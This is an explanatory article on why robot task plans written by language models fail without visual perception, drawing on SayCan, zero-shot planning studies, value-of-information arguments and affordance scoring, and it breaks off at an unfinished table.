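# Why robot task plans written by language models fail without perception, and how visual grounding has been added

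## How a language model directs a robot

Robot task planning is the problem of turning a goal into an ordered series of actions that a particular robot can carry out in a particular place. Since 2022, many researchers have used large language models, which learn to predict the next word from very large collections of text, for part of this problem. A person gives an instruction such as "put the mug in the cupboard", the language model writes out the steps, and other software moves the arm. Text from the web is useful for this because it contains a lot of general information about kitchens, such as that mugs go in cupboards and that a sponge can clean up a spill. But it contains nothing about whether the cupboard in front of this robot is open. A language model can write a fluent list of steps without any information from the robot's cameras or other sensors, so the plan may make sense for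 kitchens in general but fail in the one where the robot is working.

The risk grows in long-horizon tasks, which need many skills in a row, because an early error can spoil later steps. *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) gives the examples of cleaning a room, cooking a meal and preparing a drink, whose subtasks follow one another for minutes or hours.

### The planner and its list of skills

Most of these systems have two levels. The planner is the model that turns the instruction into an ordered list of steps, and a controller turns each step into movement. Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, distinguish the levels by their output. The high-level planner produces abstract sub-tasks, such as taking the lettuce out of the fridge, and the lower level produces commands a motor can follow, such as positions for the robot's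 hand or torques at its joints.

The steps usually come from a fixed list of skills. A skill is a short behaviour, such as "pick up the mug", that the robot's low-level controller can already run. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system in which each skill has three parts. The first is a policy, a trained function that takes the current camera image and outputs a movement of the arm, gripper or wheeled base. The second is a short text label, such as "find a sponge", which is the only part the language model receives. The third is an estimate of the probability that the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. SayCan had 551 skills in seven families, including picking, placing, opening drawers and travelling to a named spot, and they covered 17 objects.

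A language model that writes freely will suggest actions outside such a list. For example, it may say that a robot could bring someone an apple by going to a shop and buying one. SayCan instead uses the language model to score the skills on the list. Its prompt sets up a dialogue in which a user makes a request and the robot answers in numbered steps. The software gets the probability that the model assigns to each skill label as the next step and multiplies it by the skill's estimated chance of success. It runs the skill with the highest product, adds its label to the dialogue and repeats the process until the highest-scoring label is "done".

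*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work in January 2022, three months before SayCan. Huang and colleagues gave language models the name of a household task, such as "make breakfast", and one worked example of another task, and had them write the steps without further training. They tried 88 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions. Human judges accepted about 78% of the plans from the largest model, a version of GPT-3, against 70% of plans written by people. (The people had to use a restrictive graphical editor, so the comparison somewhat favors GPT-3.) However, the simulator could run only 8% of GPT-3's plans. Much of the trouble was wording. For example, the model wrote "open TV" where the simulator accepted only "switch on TV". Huang and colleagues then added a second language model that replaced each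 step with the nearest of 47,522 permitted ones, and chose a worked example close to the task. After that, 73% of the plans ran, but the judges' approval fell to 66%. The list of permitted steps limited the plans to things the robot could do, but neither model received any observation of the simulated home.

Both levels have changed since, and the lower one is now often a single vision-language-action model (VLA). It takes camera images and a short command in ordinary words and outputs motor commands, so nobody has to write a library of separate skills. In the Google DeepMind study *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) swapped the parts of such systems one at a time on simulated table-top tasks. Performance depended heavily on the choice of controller and little on the size of the planner. The worst controller was a small one that they had trained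 further on demonstrations from the same simulator. They think the extra training probably left it less able to follow slightly reworded commands. So even without a written list of skills, the planner depends on which commands the controller can follow.

According to *Triplet2Track* (2026), the planner is now typically a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Google's current planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes continuous video and leaves motor execution to a separate vision-language-action model, or VLA (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). It handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Parada (2026) announced Google's newest VLA in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

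### A mug, a cupboard and four scenes

A one-armed robot with a two-fingered gripper and a camera might be told to put the mug in the kitchen cupboard. Its skills are "go to the counter", "pick up the mug", "put down the mug", "go to the cupboard", "open the cupboard" and "put the mug in the cupboard". The obvious plan uses four of them: go to the counter, pick up the mug, go to the cupboard, put the mug in the cupboard.

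Each step has a subgoal, the intermediate state of the world that the step should bring about. For "pick up the mug", the subgoal is that the mug is in the gripper and clear of the counter. For "go to the cupboard", the subgoal is that the robot is within reach of the shelf and still holding the mug, though the second condition is not in the wording of the step.

In the open-cupboard scene the door stands open and the obvious plan works as written.

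In the shut-cupboard scene, the robot has one arm, so it must open the door before it picks up the mug, or else put the mug down to open the door. Ahn and colleagues' one-armed robot had the same constraint when it fetched a bag of chips from a drawer. It had to take the bag out, put it on the counter, close the drawer and then pick the bag up again.

In the slipping-mug scene the door is open, but the mug falls out of the gripper between the counter and the cupboard.

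In the wide-mug scene the mug is ten centimetres across and the gripper opens to eight.

The instruction is identical in all four cases, but the kitchen differs, and so does the point at which the decisive fact becomes available. A photograph taken before the first step shows whether the door is open, provided the cupboard is in the frame, but it cannot show the slip, which has not happened yet. It also shows the mug's width, though that width matters only in comparison with the robot's own gripper.

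### What the instruction leaves out

*Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of the field by Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), describes the usual formal model of such problems, the Markov decision process. In this model, the probability of each next state of the world depends on the present state and the robot's action. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. In a real kitchen, the robot cannot access the state directly. It has only observations, and several states could produce the same one. This is called partial observability, and an instruction on its own is an extreme case of it. "Put the mug in the cupboard" could apply whether the cupboard door is open or shut, and even if the robot is already holding the mug. The instruction names a goal but does not describe the room. People can leave out that description because a human listener can look.

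Ahn and colleagues note that the right skills for "bring me an apple" change if no apple is in view or if the robot already holds one. Eleven of their 101 test instructions covered this by giving the robot requests, such as putting a coke on the counter, at different stages of completion. In *Look Before You Leap*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a can of coke, which a person picks up if they can see it and otherwise looks for in the fridge or cabinets. A camera narrows down where the can might be but can't always locate it, because a can inside a closed fridge won't appear in any picture of the kitchen.

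A planner without perception receives the instruction and the list of skills but nothing from the robot's sensors. Its input is the same whether the cupboard is open or shut, so it has no basis for writing different plans. A better language model might guess more accurately how people usually leave their cupboards, but it would still be guessing. Planners that write computer code can get round this with a conditional step, such as "if the cupboard is shut, open it", but evaluating the condition still requires a sensor.

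This is easy to overlook in a working system, because the robot plainly has a camera. In the two-level arrangement the images may go to the controller alone. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues write the whole arrangement as one rule for choosing motor commands, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\pi(a \mid o, I) = \sum_{l} \pi_{\text{controller}}(a \mid o_t, l)\;\pi_{\text{planner}}(l \mid o, I)$$

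where $I$ is the instruction, $l$ a step in words, $a$ a motor command, $o_t$ the current observation and $o$ the record of observations so far. The planner's factor gives the probability of each step, and the controller's factor gives the probability of each movement once a step is fixed. Take perception away from the planner and its factor becomes $\pi_{\text{planner}}(l \mid I)$, while the image $o_t$ stays in the controller's. The robot still guides its fingers to the mug wherever the mug happens to stand. But the controller carries out the step it receives, and unless someone trained "put the mug in the cupboard" to include opening doors, good vision at the lower level will not add the missing step.

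Grounding means making the choice of steps depend on the actual scene and on what the robot can do. SayCan does this with an affordance score, which estimates from the current observation the probability that a given skill would succeed now. Another form of grounding is the success detector, a classifier that judges from observations whether a step achieved its subgoal. In both cases, the language model itself receives no images. Hu, Lin and colleagues instead gave the images to the planner. They compare a language model that relies on a separate vision module to a blind person with a sighted guide, who may describe the room accurately but leave out what matters for the task because the guide does not know what the person is trying to do.

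### Planning once and planning again

An open-loop planner plans once, while a closed-loop planner replans during the task using new information. Wang and colleagues give three reasons why planning once is unreliable in the physical world: the plan may be wrong from the start, the controller may fail to carry out a correct step, and the surroundings may change while the robot works. The first can happen in the shut-cupboard scene and the second in the slipping-mug scene.

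A closed-loop planner's control horizon is the number of planned steps the robot carries out before the planner writes a new plan. With a control horizon of one, the robot in the mug example goes to the counter, and the planner then replans the rest. With a control horizon of two, the robot also picks up the mug before the planner replans. With four, it finishes the whole plan before any scheduled replanning, so in the slipping-mug scene it would reach the shelf with an empty gripper and go through the motions of putting the mug away. Many planners therefore also replan when a step fails, which helps only if something reports the failure. In the literature that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the vast majority of methods replan either after every step or only after a failure or an intervention, and the papers seldom justify the choice.

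Systems that use a VLA to carry out commands often issue them one at a time, so they need a way to decide when each command is finished. Designers have used fixed timers and success detectors, and Hu, Shridhar and colleagues also tried having the planner predict how long each command would take.

Replanning and perception are separate properties. A planner that never receives an image can still replan from a line of text, such as "the pick-up failed", typed by a person or generated from a sensor in the gripper. A planner can also write a complete plan from one photograph and never receive another. Calling the language model again does not by itself close the loop. SayCan calls its language model before every skill, but each time the prompt gains only the label of the skill just chosen. For comparison, Ahn and colleagues tested a version without the affordance scores, and its prompt would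 be the same whether or not the mug had slipped. By the definition above, that version is an open-loop planner, even though it writes its plan one line at a time.

### Plan success and execution success

A robot can fail in choosing its steps or in carrying them out, and Ahn and colleagues measured the two separately. Plan success means that the chosen steps were right for the instruction, whether or not the robot managed to carry them out. Execution success means that the robot completed the task. For each measure, they asked three human raters and counted a success when two said yes. For execution, the raters watched the robot.

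| SayCan test | Plan success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 instructions, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| All 101 instructions, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| 15 long-horizon instructions, mock kitchen | 73% | 47% |
| 21 requests involving a drawer | 100% | 33% |

The robot learned its skills in the mock kitchen. When it moved to the real one, plan success hardly changed, but execution success dropped by 14 points. Assuming every completed task had a correct plan, the robot carried out about 88% of its correct plans in the mock kitchen and about 74% in the real one. The gap between planning and execution was largest for the drawer requests. Every plan was correct, but only 33% of attempts succeeded because the controller could not reliably perform one drawer skill after another.

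Plan success is the less settled of the two measures because whether a plan is correct depends on the scene. The obvious plan for the mug is correct if the door is open and incorrect if it is shut, and a rater who doesn't know which can only judge whether the plan sounds reasonable. Huang and colleagues noticed that their judges sometimes accepted plans from the smaller models that skipped necessary actions, probably because the judges overlooked the same gaps. In the wide-mug scene, no ordering of the robot's skills will get the mug into the cupboard, so the best available plan is to stop and say so. A score based only on whether the steps achieve the instruction would mark that plan as a failure.

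## What a planner without perception gets wrong

In three of the four mug scenes, the obvious plan fails because the planner lacks a fact. In the shut-cupboard scene, the missing fact is the state of the kitchen before the robot moves. In the slipping-mug scene, it is the outcome of a step, and in the wide-mug scene, it is what the robot's body can do. These facts come from different sources, and a planner makes different errors depending on which one it lacks.

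### The scene, the steps and the robot

A planner that lacks the starting state may leave out steps, such as opening a door, or send the robot to the wrong place. It may also plan around an object that is not there. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (Gramopadhye and Szafir, 2022) gives the example of a language model that responds to "clean the room" with a step for phoning a cleaning agency, which a robot cannot do in a house without a phone. The paper also describes a less obvious error, in which a plan for setting the table repeats "find a plate" and "put plate on table" several times. Without a list of the plates in the room, the software may match every repetition to the same plate.

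*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle absent objects. If a person asks for the knives to go in the dishwasher and the house has no dishwasher, a model may include one in the plan anyway, and the robot will try to use a machine that isn't there. The researchers gave 12 models a household task and a written list of the objects in a simulated home, and had each model write out the goal as a set of objects and their final states. Then they replaced the list with objects from an unrelated scene, so that nothing the task needed was present. In the VirtualHome simulator, 37.6% of the objects that Llama-3.3-70B mentioned were then missing from the scene, compared with 1.5% before the change. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate rose from zero to 6.0%. When the task was to turn on a washing machine that did not exist, models sometimes turned on the shower instead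 of declining. These models are now old, so the rates don't describe current ones. But all of them had the scene list in their input, and most still included missing objects in their goals, which shows that a model can fail to use the scene information it needs to plan correctly even when it has it.

A list or photograph of the starting scene would not help with the slipping mug. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes planning assumptions that fail when rovers do maintenance on the Moon. Records of the initial state go out of date, grasps fail, and some damage is permanent, such as a broken hardware connector that the rover cannot repair. A planner that gets no feedback on the outcome of a step will write later steps for a state the robot may not have reached.

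Even with a perfect view of the scene, a planner can misjudge what the robot is able to do. Tankersley, Golilarz and Korivand (2026), in *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration*, point out that language models and VLMs have no calibrated model of a robot's joints, gripper or reach. They may propose a grasp that needs a wider opening than the gripper has, or a placement that is too far away. In the real-world planning tests in *PhysVLM* (2025), planners that took images did about as well as one another when every object was within the robot's reach. Most did much worse when some objects were out of reach and the plan had to begin by moving the robot closer.

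This is why Wang and colleagues define grounding to include the robot's body as well as its surroundings. Much of the information about the body never changes, so an engineer can type "the gripper opens to eight centimetres" into the prompt once, but a sensor still has to measure the width of the mug.

### A ceiling on success

In principle, we can calculate how much a planner loses by not observing the scene. Suppose the mug is on the counter in some kitchens and on the table in others, and the robot gets one attempt at picking it up, so reaching in the wrong place ends the task.

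Some scenes share an instruction but need different plans. These two kitchens are an example, because no plan works in both. A planner without perception receives the same input for both kitchens, so it writes the same plan and must fail in at least one of them.

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two runs on the same input can produce different plans. This does not rescue the planner, because the probability of each plan is still the same in every kitchen. Write $\mu(x \mid I)$ for the probability that the planner produces plan $x$ from instruction $I$, $P(s \mid I)$ for the share of scenes that are of type $s$ when a person gives that instruction, and $\sigma(x, s)$ for the probability that plan $x$ succeeds in scene $s$. Then

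$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sum_{x} \mu(x \mid I) \left[ \sum_{s} P(s \mid I)\,\sigma(x, s) \right] \;\le\; \max_{x} \sum_{s} P(s \mid I)\,\sigma(x, s)$$

If each plan either works in a scene or does not, the term in square brackets is the share of scenes in which plan $x$ works. The planner's success rate is an average of these shares, and an average cannot be higher than its largest member. So a planner without perception cannot have a higher success rate than its best single plan.

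For example, suppose the mug is on the counter in 50% of kitchens, on the table in 30% and in an open dishwasher in 20%, and that every skill works perfectly if the plan sends the robot to the right place. A planner that picks a place at random, in proportion to these frequencies, succeeds in $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$ of attempts. A better language model might always choose the counter and succeed in 50%, but further training on text could not raise the rate any higher. A photograph of the counter would raise it to 80%, because the robot could go to the counter if the mug is in the picture and to the table if not. With a photograph of the table as well, the robot could work out that a mug in neither place must be in the dishwasher, and the rate would rise to 100%.

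Decision theorists measure this gap as the value of information. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) defines the expected value of perfect information as the expected value with that information minus the expected value without it. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, perfect information in the mug example is worth $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, give the general result for partially observable problems. There the robot works from a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Let $V^{CL}$ be the best expected reward for a robot that updates its belief after every observation, and $V^{OL}$ the best for one that ignores observations. Then

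$$V^{CL} \ge V^{OL}$$

This follows because the value of a belief is a convex function of its probabilities. In the mug example, the value of a belief is its largest probability. Before looking, the belief is $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, so its value is 0.5. After looking everywhere, the belief puts probability 1 on one place, so its value is 1. By Jensen's inequality for convex functions, the average value after an observation is never below the value of the average belief. If no possible observation would change what the robot does, the two are equal and the robot gains nothing by looking.

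### Plans that work in every scene

The ceiling depends on the best single plan, which may not be the obvious one. Meuleau and Smith point out in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012), a NASA study motivated by daily plans for Mars rovers, that the best plan for an uncertain starting state may not be the best plan for any one of the possible states.

The cupboard illustrates this. Suppose "open the cupboard" does nothing when the door is already open. The robot can go to the cupboard, open it, go to the counter, pick up the mug, go back and put the mug away. This six-step plan works whether the door was open or shut, so a planner that receives no images can write it. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the plan succeeds about 74% of the time. A four-step plan that skips the first two steps succeeds about 81% of the time, but only in kitchens where the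 door is open. The longer plan is therefore the better choice unless the door is open in more than about 90% of kitchens. At 90%, a planner that could see the door and choose accordingly would succeed about 81% of the time, a gain of only seven points over either fixed plan. Laouar and colleagues' algorithm saves computation by disregarding observations when this kind of gain, called the value of information, is low.

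Researchers call a plan like this conformant. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that solves the problem from every possible initial state. Some physical tasks have such a plan. *Interactive Perception* (2016) describes how Erdmann and Mason oriented a flat part that had landed at random on a tray, without a sensor or any knowledge of where it started. Their algorithm used a simple model of how parts slide and hit walls to find a series of tilts that brought the part to one known orientation. Mannam, Volkov and colleagues found in simulations and with real robots that even random action sequences, if long enough, reduce uncertainty about an object's position (*Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*, 2018).

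However, many household tasks have no conformant plan. Trying all three mug locations in a row would work only if closing the gripper on nothing did no harm and the later attempts did not knock the mug out of the robot's hand. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* notes more generally that planners that can include sensing actions can solve some problems that conformant planners cannot.

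### Common sense and search skills

One objection is that most kitchens are predictable. If 95% of mugs were on the counter, a planner without a camera could guess a mug's location correctly at most 95% of the time, and one with good general knowledge could get close to that.

In *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision*, Jansen (2020) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of requests and plans from ALFRED, a set of household tasks in simulated homes. The model received requests such as "put a hot piece of bread on a plate" but no images. For requests outside its training data, 26% of its plans matched the reference plan completely. When Jansen also supplied the starting location, usually the place where the first object was, the figure rose to 58%.

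General knowledge helped the planner a great deal in 2020, but adding one fact about the scene, the starting location, more than doubled its success. Jansen then examined 100 of the plans that were still wrong. Of these, 45% had a wrong location and only 4% had a wrong object, because requests usually name the object but do not say where everything is. Nearly a third of the errors may have come from faults in the requests or reference plans, so the model's true performance was probably better. The model also often put used cutlery in the fridge or microwave, a pattern it had learned from its training data. Such patterns help only when the robot's home resembles the homes in the data.

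Current models have the same difficulty. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared planners that guess unseen facts with planners that rely only on what they have observed. Both kinds received text feedback as they acted, so neither planned entirely without perception. In a game about finding a coin in a set of rooms, the guessing planners received accurate statistics about which rooms adjoined. They needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model and solved a similar share of the games, but they made more failed attempts. Without the statistics, guessing saved little. The models that wrote formal descriptions of the problem also treated the probabilities nearly as facts. Because all the statistics were accurate, the experiment could not measure what happens when common sense is wrong. It also did not test the risk that a robot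 acting on a wrong guess may break something, because a failed move in the game changes nothing.

A high average success rate can also hide failures concentrated in certain homes. With a ceiling of 95%, a planner without perception might succeed every time in most homes and fail every time in those where people keep their mugs somewhere unusual. Common sense is also less useful for determining the outcomes of steps. Even a reliable estimate that one grasp in ten fails would not show a planner which grasp has just failed.

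A different objection is that a skill can supply the missing perception. SayCan's skill list included searches such as "find a sponge". If the robot has a "find the mug" skill, a single plan beginning with that step works in all three kitchens. The ceiling argument is still valid, but its premise that the scenes need different plans is then false for these kitchens. The robot still needs a camera, but the controller uses it rather than the planner doing so.

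I think this is the stronger objection, because a good set of skills can remove much of the uncertainty a planner would otherwise face.

A skill can handle a misplaced mug more easily than a shut door, because the door changes the order of the steps. A search also may not find the object. Unless the planner receives that result, its next step is still "pick up the mug", and nothing prompts it to consider fetching a glass or asking the person. Searching also takes time, so general knowledge remains useful for deciding where to look. *GAVEL* (2026) keeps a probability for each place where an unseen object might be, uses these to estimate the cost of carrying out a plan, and reorders the tasks as the robot works.

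### Mischaracterised and missing subgoals

A plan can have sensible steps in a sensible order and still fail because a step asks for the wrong thing or leaves something out. Garrabé, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics*, define these two errors formally. They describe each skill by the set of states from which it can start, $\mathcal{I}$, a rule for acting and a condition for stopping. A skill also has a set of successful outcomes, $\mathcal{O}_s$, and a set of failures. For a series of skills to work, every successful outcome of one skill must be a state from which the next can start:

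$$\mathcal{O}_{s,i} \subset \mathcal{I}_{i+1}$$

The subgoal $\mathcal{G}_i$ of a planned step is also a set of states, containing every state that satisfies the step as the planner worded it. Garrabé and colleagues compare these subgoals with a sequence of ground-truth subgoals, $\mathcal{G}_{g,i}$, that achieves the task and in which a single skill leads from each subgoal to the next.

A subgoal is mischaracterised if $\mathcal{G}_i \not\subseteq \mathcal{G}_{g,i}$, meaning that some states satisfy the wording of the step but not the needs of the task. One of the paper's examples is plugging in a charger. "Pick up the charger" allows the robot to hold it anywhere, but the next step works only if the robot holds it by the plug. This kind of error is hard to recover from because the step appears to have gone well. The slipping mug is the same kind of error, since a robot can satisfy the wording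 of "go to the cupboard" with an empty gripper.

A plan is missing a subgoal if getting from one subgoal to the next takes more than one skill. Garrabé and colleagues give the example of a robot that tries to grasp an object without first moving to it. In the shut-cupboard scene, the last step of the obvious plan takes four skills: put down the mug, open the cupboard, pick up the mug and put it in the cupboard.

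Not all of these errors come from a lack of perception. Garrabé and colleagues tested a simulated home robot on 50 pick-and-place tasks, each worded three ways. The instructions included the object's starting place, and grasps failed at random 10% of the time. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a plan and then the code for each step, and 10.7% of attempts succeeded. When the same model also wrote out the expected outcome of each step before writing any code, 87.3% succeeded, although the robot had no new information about the scene. So most of the original failures came from poorly specified steps.

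The random grasp failures limited what better wording could achieve. Each task needs one grasp, so a system that gets no feedback on failed grasps should succeed about 90% of the time at best. The version with expected outcomes scored just under this. A baseline in which GPT-4o wrote all the code at once reached 92.7%, a difference from 90% that chance could explain. When the researchers added feedback that let the robot retry, success rose to 96%.

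### How errors compound

Longer plans give errors more chances to occur. If $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ works, given that all the earlier steps worked, then a plan of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$\Pr(\text{all steps work}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If every step works 95% of the time, a ten-step plan succeeds with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, and a twenty-step plan with probability 0.36. For a ten-step plan to succeed 90% of the time, each step must work about 99% of the time. These probabilities are then multiplied by the chance that the plan guessed the scene correctly. In the example with three mug locations, the best single plan was right in half the kitchens. With four steps that each work 95% of the time, it would succeed in about 41% of attempts.

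If the robot detected every failed step and could retry it once under the same conditions, each step would work 99.75% of the time, and a ten-step plan would succeed about 97.5% of the time. A planner without perception or any other feedback can't detect a failed step, so it can't retry it. Even with perfect detection, a retry doesn't help if the mug has smashed.

The simple power formula assumes that steps fail independently, but real errors often cluster. In Jansen's experiment, 69% of individual commands were right. If errors were independent, a plan of average length (7.5 commands) would be entirely right only about 6% of the time, but 26% of the plans were. Some of this clustering came from the scoring, because one extra command pushed all the later ones out of position and made them count as wrong. In a real kitchen, a wrong guess about the scene also causes several errors at once.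 If the mug is not on the counter, going to the counter, picking up the mug and putting it away all fail.

### Executable plans and correct plans

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang et al., 2022) shows that a plan that sounds right can be far from executable. The researchers compared their planners, which could not see the simulated homes, to the people who had written plans for the same simulator by imagining a home.

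The plans were scored for executability and correctness. A plan was executable if the simulator could parse it and each action was possible when it came up. For example, the fridge had to be open before the robot could take out the milk. Executability was averaged over seven simulated homes. For correctness, ten people judged whether the steps would complete the task, whether or not the simulator could run them. In the table, "translated" means that a second model replaced each step with the nearest permitted action.

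| Planner | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 39% | 29% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 18% | 65% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 8% | 78% |
| Codex, 12 billion, translated | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, translated | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion, with further training on plans from the simulator | 66% | 65% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

Without translation, the model with the most convincing plans had the fewest that ran. The smaller models' executability is misleading because many of their plans repeated the prompt's worked example, which was for a different task. Translation also caused errors. It handled compound instructions badly, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and some plans stopped too early because the simulator had no action close enough to the next step. A plan counted as both executable and correct if it ran and satisfied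 at least 70% of the judges. About 66% of the human plans met this standard, and all the language models were well below it.

Much of the trouble was wording, so these results do not directly measure the effect of missing perception. Some of the remaining failures may have come from the particular homes and others from mistakes that would make a plan fail in any home, and the averages do not separate them. The design also assumed that a plan referred to only one object of each kind, so the planner could not handle a request to stack two plates beside a cup.

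Later that year, Gramopadhye and Szafir added scene information to Huang and colleagues' method. Their version used a list of the objects in the home and their locations to choose a worked example and to match each step to a particular object. They ran both versions on 100 household tasks with the same small model, GPT2-large. The share of steps that ran before the plan failed rose from 16.4% to 50.8% with scene information. Most of this gain came from matching steps to objects that were present, which alone raised the share to 43.9%. They scored correctness by comparing each plan's changes to the home with those of a human-written plan, and this score rose from 33.3% to 49.0%.

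The model was small even for 2022. The object list came from the simulator, so it had none of the mistakes a camera system would make, yet about half the steps still did not run. A few months earlier, Ahn and colleagues had made a related comparison on a physical robot by removing the affordance scores from SayCan.

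## Affordance scores: weighing each step against the current scene

SayCan's language model received no images, so only the affordance scores could change with the scene. SayCan multiplied these scores by the language model's scores, so the same instruction could lead to different steps in different kitchens.

### The product and its assumptions

SayCan runs whichever skill is most likely to make progress on the instruction. A skill can make progress by succeeding or, conceivably, by failing in a helpful way, so

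$$p(\text{progress}) = p(\text{success})\,p(\text{progress} \mid \text{success}) + p(\text{failure})\,p(\text{progress} \mid \text{failure})$$

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill never makes progress, which removes the last term. They take the chance that a successful skill makes progress to be $p(\ell \mid I)$, the probability that the language model gives to the skill's label $\ell$ as the next step for instruction $I$. With $s$ for the current state of the world, this leaves

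$$p(\text{progress} \mid I, s, \ell) \;\propto\; p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell)\;\, p(\ell \mid I)$$

The factor containing $s$ is the affordance score, and $p(\ell \mid I)$ is the language score. In one of the paper's examples, "pick up the sponge" has the highest language score, but its affordance score is low because the robot can't reach a sponge from its current position. The robot runs "find a sponge" instead.

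Treating every failure as zero progress ignores harm. A grasp that misses the mug counts the same as one that knocks it to the floor, even though the robot can't try again if the mug breaks.

The assumption about successful skills matters more for the shut cupboard. Since $p(\ell \mid I)$ does not contain $s$, the formula gives a successful "pick up the mug" the same usefulness whether the door is open or shut. For a one-armed robot, picking up the mug helps if the door is open but gets in the way if the door is shut. The language score also shifts with wording, because it is a probability of words. Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelling, an "a" where the model would predict "an", or a prompt with too many examples about apples can distort it.

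### Where the affordance scores came from

For picking up objects, Ahn and colleagues trained the scores by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Each attempt earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the expected reward from a given camera image is roughly the probability of success. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimate for each moment towards the estimate for the next one, so over many attempts the final reward comes to influence the estimates for the earliest images. Most of the attempts took place in a simulator, and another network made the simulated images look more like photographs.

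The result is a value function $v(s)$, the estimated reward if the robot makes the best available movement. In practice its raw values were not probabilities. They bottomed out at about 0.2 when a pick was impossible and reached about 0.5 when it succeeded, so the researchers stretched that range:

$$p_{\text{pick}} = \text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here "clamp" means cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. A raw value of 0.35 becomes a score of 0.5.

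The value function also came from a different controller than the one that moved the arm. Policies that imitated human demonstrations succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning, so the robot acted with the imitation policies and used the reinforcement-learning model only for scores. A skill could therefore score high even if the controller moving the arm performed it badly.

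The other skills did not use a learned value function at all:

| Skill | Affordance score in SayCan |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Learned from camera images |
| Go to a place, or find an object | Distance to a location known in advance |
| Put down an object | Always 1.0 |
| Open, close, fill or empty a drawer | Possible whenever the robot is next to the drawer |
| Done | Always 0.1 |

The paper's main text describes a placing score based on the gripper's state, but the appendix lists the score as 1.0. Ahn and colleagues reasoned that the language model would already choose "put down" after "pick up". The fixed score of 0.1 for "done" was meant to end the plan when no other skill was feasible.

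SayCan's formula puts the state of the world into every affordance score, but in 2022 only the picking scores came from images. "Find a sponge" took the robot to coordinates that the researchers had supplied, so the kitchen tests left out uncertainty about where objects were. The drawer scores were based on whether the robot was next to the drawer, so they could not reflect its frequent failures to open the drawer wide enough or shut it completely. This helps explain why every drawer plan was right but only a third of the attempts worked.

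### What the scores added

To measure the effect of the scores, Ahn and colleagues compared SayCan with two versions that lacked them. The first ran the skill with the highest language score. The second let the language model write steps freely and matched each one to the nearest skill, much like the translation method of Huang, Abbeel and colleagues. All three used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and planned for the 101 kitchen instructions, including the 11 that depended on the current state of the robot or the kitchen.

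| Version | Correct plans, all 101 instructions | Correct plans, 11 state-dependent instructions |
|---|---|---|
| With affordance scores | 84% | 64% |
| Language scores only | 67% | 18% |
| Written freely, then matched to skills | 74% | 36% |

The gap is largest on the instructions that depend on the current state, as expected if missing perception is the problem. But there are only 11 of these instructions, so 64%, 18% and 36% amount to seven, two and four correct plans, and a few lucky or unlucky cases could change the result. The other 90 instructions give a more reliable comparison. Based on the rounded percentages, SayCan planned about 87% of them correctly, compared with about 73% with language scores only and 79% with free writing. Most of SayCan's additional correct plans came from these 90 instructions.

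Ahn and colleagues' claim that grounding "nearly doubles the performance over the non-grounded baselines" fits their earlier tests with FLAN, a language model with 137 billion parameters, but not the PaLM results in the table. With FLAN, plan success was 70% with affordance scores, 38% with language scores only and 43% with free writing. With PaLM, the 84% success rate with affordance scores was only a quarter higher than the 67% with language scores only. In *Towards Helpful Robots*, Google's announcement of the PaLM results, Ichter and Hausman (2022) say that grounding nearly halves errors. That is accurate for the comparison with language scores only, where errors fell from 33% to 16%. Compared with free writing, errors fell from 26% to 16%, or somewhat more than a third.

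Changing the language model from FLAN to PaLM reduced the benefit of the scores from 32 points to 17, because a better language model makes fewer mistakes for the scores to correct. On the 11 state-dependent instructions, however, SayCan planned 64% correctly with either model, as one would expect if the remaining plans failed for lack of information about the scene.

The versions without scores have results only for plan success, so the experiment does not show how much the scores contributed to SayCan's execution rates of 74% in the mock kitchen and 60% in the real one. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's planning errors to the language model, often because it ended a long task too early, and 35% to the affordance scores. About 16 of the 101 plans were wrong, so the affordance scores account for around six of them.

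### A shut door and a full hand

The affordance score estimates whether a skill would work now. In the shut-cupboard scene, the robot starts at the counter with an empty gripper, and the problem arises at a later step. The scores in this table are invented to show the mechanism.

| Moment | Skill | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
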